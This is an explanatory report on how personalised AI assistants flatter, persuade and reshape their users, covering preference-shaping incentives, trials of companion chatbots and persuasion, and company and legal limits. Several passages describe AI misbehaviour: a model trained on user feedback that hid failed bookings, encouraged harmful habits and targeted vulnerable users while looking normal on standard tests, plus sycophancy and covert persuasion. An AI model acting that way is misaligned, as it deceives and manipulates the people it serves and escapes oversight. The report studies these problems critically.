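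Any of these remedies can go too far. A model that has learned to resist pressure may refuse to concede when the user is right, or lecture the grieving son about response times. Developers therefore need to test models on correct claims as well as false ones, and count how often the model wrongly disagrees.

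## How tailored systems change their users

An assistant that adapts to people can also change them. In the *Science* experiments on sycophantic advice, one agreeable conversation left people more convinced that they were right and more eager to ask the AI again. If Marta likes her assistant's answers more after a year, the assistant may have adapted to her, or she may have come to like the way it answers.

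### Satisfying a preference and shaping one

An assistant satisfies a preference when it gives someone what they already want, and shapes one when it changes what they will want later. If Owen asks for a thriller and enjoys the one he gets, the assistant has satisfied a preference, but if a year of its recommendations leaves him bored by everything except thrillers, it has probably shaped his preferences.

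Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. A wider definition of manipulation would also include influence that contains no false statement but works only while the person doesn't realise what is happening, such as timing a request for the hour when someone is loneliest. Dependence is a need for the product that comes from using it and outlasts the enjoyment or benefit.

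A tutor might assign harder novels to a student who reads only thrillers. The student finds them a slog at first, but by summer reads them for pleasure. A companion app might tell a user who starts with ten minutes of chat a day that it missed them, and by summer the user feels uneasy on any evening without it. Both people now want something new, and both may say they are glad of the change, so asking them afterwards does not distinguish the two cases.

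The tutor's plan would still work if the tutor explained all of it in the first lesson, but the app could hardly announce that it will claim to miss people so that they feel bad about leaving. The student can also go on enjoying hard books without the tutor, while the app's user is left with a need that only the app can meet. Both tests apply to how a product behaves, not to what type of product it is. A tutor who shames students for liking thrillers fails the first, and a companion that helps a shy person practise for conversations with colleagues may pass both. Needing a particular companion is not always bad, since people need their friends, but friends usually give something in return.

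### Why future approval can reward changing the user

A system can learn to shape its users without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain this incentive with a model in which the way users score the system's actions can change. For example, a companion app can suggest reading a novel or having a long chat on each of two evenings, and it earns the user's approval score each time. On the first evening, the user would give the novel 6 and the chat 4. A long chat changes their tastes, so on the second evening they would give another chat 10 and the novel 3.

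| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then novel | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Novel, then chat | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Chat, then novel | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Chat, then chat | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The app does best by suggesting the novel if the developer rewards it only for tonight's score, but by suggesting the chat if the reward covers both evenings, because the chat loses 2 points at first and gains 4 later. Trying both plans during training and reinforcing the one with the higher total is enough to teach the app which to suggest.

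The user would originally have rated two evenings of chat at 8 points and two evenings of reading at 12. With their changed tastes, they would rate the chats at 20 and the reading at 6. Each version of the user prefers its own way of life, and it is hard to say whose preferences should count. Considered preferences do not settle this, because the two versions may reach different conclusions on reflection.

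The same numbers would describe the tutor if the chat were a hard novel and the easy novel were a thriller, so approval scores alone cannot show whether a change is welcome. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example of a system that exposes a man to conspiracy theories because he will then enjoy more of them. The same mathematics can also describe a situation in which the influence seems desirable.

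One remedy is to reward only immediate approval, which removes the incentive in the table. But it encourages influence that wins approval now and does damage later, such as clickbait that reduces a reader's trust. Another is to judge the system by the user's original tastes, but this can entrench a view they would have outgrown. A stricter rule would allow only plans that every version of the user rates at least as highly as having no system. If the user would otherwise read easy books, that rule blocks the companion, but it also blocks the tutor, because the student's original tastes favour thrillers by 12 to 8. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

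Ordinary preference training scores a reply soon after the model gives it, so the incentive to change users over time is probably weak. The incentive is stronger when a company chooses between versions of a product by counting return visits, because this test favours anything that brings people back, including a need for the product that they didn't have before.

### From simulated users to real ones

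In 2024 the worry was based largely on simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage bad habits, hide failed bookings and agree with extreme political opinions. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from background information and behaved normally with the rest.

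Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and a company that looked at average behaviour could have missed the problem. Mixing in safety training, or using a judge model to filter the data, helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. However, the researchers had another model write background details implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real profiles rarely contain such a clear signal, so the experiment shows that targeting is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is in a product.

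Milder problems have since appeared in live products, such as GPT-4o's flattery and the Meta test model's needless goodbyes. These behaviours were general rather than aimed at a few vulnerable users. Trials with real people give better evidence of how chatbots affect users, although the researchers choose the chatbot's behaviour instead of letting it emerge from training.

### Five days with a personalised adviser

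*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the most direct test of personalisation. It analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Everybody first answered a long survey about their personality, values, work and life events. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions, the memory chatbot received a running summary of earlier sessions, and the survey chatbot received a profile written from the person's answers.

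Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much more personalised than the control, but did not feel closer to them. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and the averages were almost identical, at 4.16 for the control, 4.18 for memory and 4.22 for the survey profile. People also found all three chatbots more competent and useful as the days passed. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, though the set topic changed each day, which may have contributed.

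Where the groups differed, the effects of personalisation were mixed:

| Difference from control, in standard deviations | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, averaged over the study | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice, first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Extra daily rise in that willingness | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.05 |
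| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable, at the end | −0.23 | −0.16 |

On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice. Willingness then rose in every group, and faster with the survey profile, but judging by the daily figure, this group had closed only about half of the gap by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them until they get used to it.

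That explanation does not fit the memory group, because its chatbot had no memories on the first day. But it had the same instructions for personalising as the survey chatbot, including a statement that the user's personal context was available. The researchers acknowledge that the difference in prompts may explain the first-day result. The published personalised prompt also includes instructions, absent from the control prompt, to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions. The first-day gap may therefore come from a change in style unrelated to information about the user. Because the prompts stayed different all week, later comparisons with the control group are uncertain for the same reason. Comparisons between the two personalised groups are less affected because their prompts were nearly the same.

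The effect on comfort with human advisers depended on the method of personalisation. After adjusting for people's answers before the study, the control group was 0.62 points less comfortable asking friends than asking a chatbot, and 0.66 points less comfortable asking experts. The memory group did not differ significantly from the control group. With the survey profile, the gaps were only about 0.37 and 0.36 points, though the result for friends narrowly missed significance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the control and memory chatbots reduced comfort with human advice and the survey chatbot did not. They speculate that a chatbot seems more like a person when it recalls yesterday's conversation than when it works from a large file. The trial had no group that went without AI, so it is weak evidence that the chatbots caused a decline.

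Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details that participants shared rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 with memory, yet the two groups described their conversations as equally intimate. The result was exploratory, and the difference in overall averages was not quite significant. If it is confirmed, people could be adding to their profiles faster than they realise. Personalisation did not make participants more likely to regret what they had shared, or to accept impossible suggestions in a separate task.

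### Attachment over several weeks

Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial found that people's enjoyment of relationship-seeking chatbots faded while their sadness at parting grew. People who had talked to these chatbots were also 6 points out of 100 more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding versions, though they did not find their chatbots more helpful. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, and people liked the most intense version less.

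At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Participants were about twice as likely to do this as a separate group who had used it only once, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random. The researchers also classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. Small random changes in the ratings would put some people in that class by chance, so the difference between chatbot versions is more informative than the total. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of an avoidant one. When people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with an avoidant one, the difference was one more person for every 11.

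In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much the chatbot took the user's side instead of how warm it was. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The sycophantic group was still more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the chatbot, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, so the effects in everyday use may be smaller.

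In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose a personality may therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, while those in the sycophantic and neutral groups of Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt slightly more understood. The topics of conversation may explain this one difference between the trials' results, since half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed politics and all of Ibrahim and colleagues' asked for personal advice. In both trials, the more appealing chatbot changed what people wanted without improving their wellbeing,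 so its effects were more like the companion's than the tutor's.

Neither result depended on stored information about the user. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with memory, which made no difference to enjoyment or wellbeing. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Even without memory, people thought the relationship-seeking versions were more personalised, so a warm manner can apparently make people feel known.

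### How much of AI's persuasive power comes from tailoring

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in conversations meant to persuade. The best measurement of how much tailoring adds to AI's persuasiveness comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models and measured the change in opinion in points out of 100.

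| What the researchers compared | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| A model told only to be as persuasive as possible, compared with no persuasion | 8.3 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o, compared with an earlier one | +3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o, compared with a 200-word message | +2.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with the basic instruction | +2.3 |
| Information about the person, compared with none | +0.4 |

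The information included people's initial opinion and their reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party. The researchers tried putting it in the prompt, fine-tuning with it and using it to select replies. No method added more than a point. Models persuaded mainly by fitting many claims into their replies, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

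These figures measure the value of a profile, but a conversation involves some tailoring even without one, because the model can answer the objection somebody has just raised. This may partly explain why conversations worked better than fixed messages. Conversations also leave room for more facts, though, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, are more optimistic about matching messages to psychology. They used GPT-3 to write iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and somebody "reserved and quiet". In samples of 120 and 471, people tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but not the one that matched their agreeableness. Telling people that an AI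 had tailored the advertisements to personality made no significant difference. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* similarly found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers measured. In those two samples, Matz and colleagues asked people which of two opposite advertisements appealed more, so they compared a matched message with a mismatched one rather than with a good message written for everybody. People can also find an advertisement appealing without changing their opinion or buying the phone. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions before and after, and compared the results with those of an equally persuasive model that lacked the personal information. Their small effect is the better guide to what a profile adds in a political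 argument, while psychological matching may matter more for a short advertisement with few facts. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also warn against treating their earlier null result, from messages tailored to demographics, as proof that personalisation cannot work.

All these experiments ensured that people saw the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the assistant has to wait for a relevant moment in the conversation. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and asked people who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's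 view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The stealth arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point in the stealth group and 21 in the open group, and the 1-point change could be due to chance. Four in ten people in the stealth group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. Low exposure explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The stealth arguments were also shorter, typically 54 words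 per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

The stealth group still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though its members used it as much as the others during the trial. A company could push users harder or train a model specifically to persuade, and Velez and colleagues warn that even small effects could matter in a close election. However, they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to shift easily, so the effect might be smaller on a more divisive one.

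The trial does not measure what tailoring contributed, because no group received the same stealth arguments from a chatbot with no information about them. It does give a hint about whether a profile might help a chatbot choose when to raise a subject. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

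## Limits on what may be tailored

Proposed limits on tailoring depend on what the assistant changes about its answers, and on whether the user asked for the change or knows about it. Most people would be happy for an assistant to learn that they like short answers, but few would accept one that secretly argued against their opinions, as Velez and colleagues' chatbot did.

### What may vary with the user

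It is easiest to agree that tone, length, language and the amount of background may be tailored, because users usually notice a bad fit and can say so. ChatGPT has separate controls for warmth and emoji, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Companies usually do not tailor facts, safety or the treatment of other people's interests.

Simplifying an answer can change its substance. Guan and colleagues illustrate tailoring with two answers about gene editing. The one for a bioethicist mentions uncertainty about off-target effects, which are changes to the wrong part of the DNA. The one for the general public compares gene editing to a smart eraser and says doctors are still testing its safety. This second answer is easier to follow but leaves out the specific risk, which a patient considering treatment would need to know about.

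A fixed safety standard can require different answers for different people. Someone with a penicillin allergy needs a warning that others don't, and OpenAI applies extra safeguards to users under 18.

People disagree about whether AI products should tailor moral, religious and political framing. In another of Guan and colleagues' examples, two people ask what happens after death. The non-religious person gets an account of brain activity and organ failure, and the Christian gets "Scripture teaches us" and a promise of eternal life. A chaplain might give the Christian the same answer, which is honest as long as it presents the promise as Christian teaching. The answer is harder to defend if the system guessed the person's religion from old chats, since someone raised as a Christian may be asking because they have begun to doubt.

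### An order to agree, a weakness for praise and a political question

Suppose Owen writes "Always agree with me" in his custom instructions. The assistant can obey on matters of taste, or when he rehearses his café pitch and wants an enthusiastic listener. But if he asks whether 400 customers a day is realistic, agreeing would mislead him about something he presumably wants to know. Months later, he may have forgotten the instruction and mistake the assistant's agreement for its real judgement. A sensible assistant would point out the conflict and ask whether he still wants agreement. It should not help him assure his sister, who is lending him money, that the café is certain to make a profit.

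Suppose Marta's profile suggests that she accepts more suggestions after a compliment. She never asked for compliments, and using them to win her agreement would probably stop working if the assistant told her what it was doing. This is manipulation by the test used in the previous section to distinguish the tutor from the companion app. If her profile also shows that she abandons drafts after harsh criticism, the assistant could reasonably begin its feedback with what works in a draft, but it should still include every serious criticism.

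Two voters with opposed politics who ask whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs should get the same figures and the same account of what economists are unsure about. If one answer emphasises job losses and the other emphasises higher pay, the voters may reach opposite conclusions even if every sentence is true. A company could test for this by showing both answers to people who don't know which voter got which, and asking them what each answer implies. Either voter can still ask for the best case for one side, knowing that the answer will be one-sided.

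### Bounded personalisation

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues' *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposed a general three-tier framework for setting limits, a year before ChatGPT had a memory. Governments set restrictions that nobody can override, such as a ban on child abuse material. Companies add rules for their own products, so a bank might forbid its assistant to swear. Users then tailor whatever the first two tiers leave open.

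They argue for this partly by listing the benefits and harms personalisation could bring. It could save people time and serve those whom a shared model serves badly, but it could also encourage over-reliance, invade privacy, reinforce people's biases and deepen political division. Users can tell fairly well whether an answer is convenient, but they are badly placed to notice a slowly growing dependence and have little reason to consider harm to strangers. This supports giving users a lot of freedom, but not the final say on everything.

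One objection to such limits is that someone must choose them. Guan and colleagues also put universal values above personal preferences and say that ethical principles determine how much each value counts, but people disagree about ethical principles. A government can also abuse the power to set values that override personal preferences. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which puts political content beyond the user's choice. Companies have a commercial interest in where the limits are set.

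A defender can reply that bounds exist even when unwritten, because a company's instructions to its raters already favour some answers over others. That is a good reason to publish the bounds, but it does not show which bounds are right. The three tiers assign decisions to governments, companies and users without settling who should decide disputed matters such as political framing.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues also regard enforcing these limits as an unsolved problem. Enforcement is probably easier when a company personalises a model by adding text about the user to its context, because the company can train one model to put the company's rules above that text. An adapter trained on a user's reactions might make the model less likely to follow the rules, so the company would have to check each adapter.

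### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly divides its rules into hard rules and defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and breaking the law. Among the defaults, the model can adjust its tone based on hints, but it may depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes".

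OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says the guidance is now based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to the user. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear.

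These rules deal with the two voters and Marta's weakness for praise. They are less clear about Owen, because his order is explicit and so could override the default of truthfulness.

A new part of the Spec covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that the model should not use stored information "merely because it is available" or treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Marta's French entry would break the second rule. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. A draft to a user's colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy she mentioned in an earlier chat.

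Anthropic published its current style of constitution, a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, in January 2026. The two documents compare as follows:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customisation | Style adapts to the user, and a change of perspective needs a request | Users can ask for things such as swearing or harsh feedback, within limits set by Anthropic and the business running the product |
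| Flattery | Warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" | Claude "should not flatter" |
| Reliance | The model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection |

The companies differ most over honesty. Anthropic's constitution rules out even white lies, and users cannot switch this off. Playing a role does not count as lying if both sides understand that it is a role. Claude could therefore play an enthusiastic listener for Owen, but it could not sincerely tell him that the café will succeed.

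Both companies appeal to users' considered preferences, which creates a risk of paternalism. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. The model can mention that a user may regret sending an angry email, but must not treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI says that its models still do not fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans on the day it published the revision, but left the main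 GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The pregnancy example arguably has this weakness, since few people would want the draft to mention the pregnancy. An example like Owen's instruction would be more useful.

### What users can see and change

Participants in *PRISM-X* found active methods, such as writing instructions, more acceptable than passive ones (74.2 compared with 52.5 out of 100), yet ChatGPT saved nearly all the memories that Dash and colleagues studied without a recognisable request. The main controls have different limits:

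| Control | What it does | What it may leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Shows stored notes or a summary | Past chats that the system can still search |
| Editing | Corrects later answers | The chat that led to the mistake |
| Deleting | Removes a note or chat | Other copies of the same fact |
| Switching off memory | Stops its use in new answers | The stored notes, until the user deletes them |
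| Refusing training | Keeps later chats out of future models | Models already trained on earlier chats |
| Refusing personalised advertising | Stops the use of the profile to choose advertisements | The advertisements |

If Marta deletes the note about French but keeps the chat with her landlord's email, the system may draw the same conclusion again. Telling the assistant to forget something is less reliable than using the settings, because the model may have no confirmation that the deletion worked. Under the revised Spec, the model must not claim to have deleted or forgotten something without that confirmation.

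The Spec also requires the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly, and KIberblick suggests testing this by asking why an answer was personalised. But a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation. Marta would learn more by asking the same question several times in ordinary chats and several times in temporary ones, which leave out her memories.

Another approach is to warn users before the system stores anything. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions to reveal less about the person asking. More than 94 per cent of the rewordings prevented the sensitive inference while keeping roughly the same meaning, though the researchers judged meaning with an automatic similarity measure.

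Companies can also use a profile to choose advertisements. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that they would not influence answers and that users could turn off personalisation and clear the data used for it. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of advertising. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements since December 2025. The launch excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and users elsewhere had no way to opt out other than not talking to the AI.

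### European law on profiling and manipulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their preferences. A system that infers notes about Marta from her chats is probably profiling her. The company must have a legal ground for keeping the notes, tell her about it, give her a copy on request and correct mistakes. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop. Using data about her health, religion or political opinions usually requires her explicit consent, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals such things indirectly.

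The regulation's strictest rule on profiling restricts only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A slanted answer to a political question would probably fall outside it. Marta's right to move her data to a competitor covers what she provided but not what the company inferred from it. Her right to deletion is hard to apply to any traces of her data in the shared weights.

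Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI products that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

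Companies can flatter users heavily without breaking these rules. A compliment that gets Marta to accept a suggestion seldom causes significant harm, and a regulator would struggle to prove that a year of such compliments had caused it. The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, although a lonely person's social situation might qualify.

### American and Chinese rules on companion chatbots

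New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, defines a companion partly by its personalisation. A companion remembers earlier conversations and preferences, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant with a memory may fall outside this definition if it never starts emotional conversations. The operator of a companion must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and must remind users, at the start and at least every three hours during continuing use, that they are not talking to a human.

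California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar suicide procedure, and requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might mistake it for one. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours, and the operator must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither state's law stops a companion chatbot from using an adult's profile to flatter them. Washington State's House Bill 2225 restricts excessive praise meant to create attachment or prolong use, but only for minors and only from January 2027.

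Since May 2025, Utah has barred mental health chatbots from using what someone types to choose or customise advertisements for other products. The rule does not apply to general assistants.

China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, go furthest. Providers must not pander excessively to users, encourage emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. They must remind users that they are talking to an AI, notify them of their usage time after two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. They also need separate consent to train on sensitive personal data from conversations. The measures do not define excessive pandering. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, so they may not cover an office assistant that praises every business plan.
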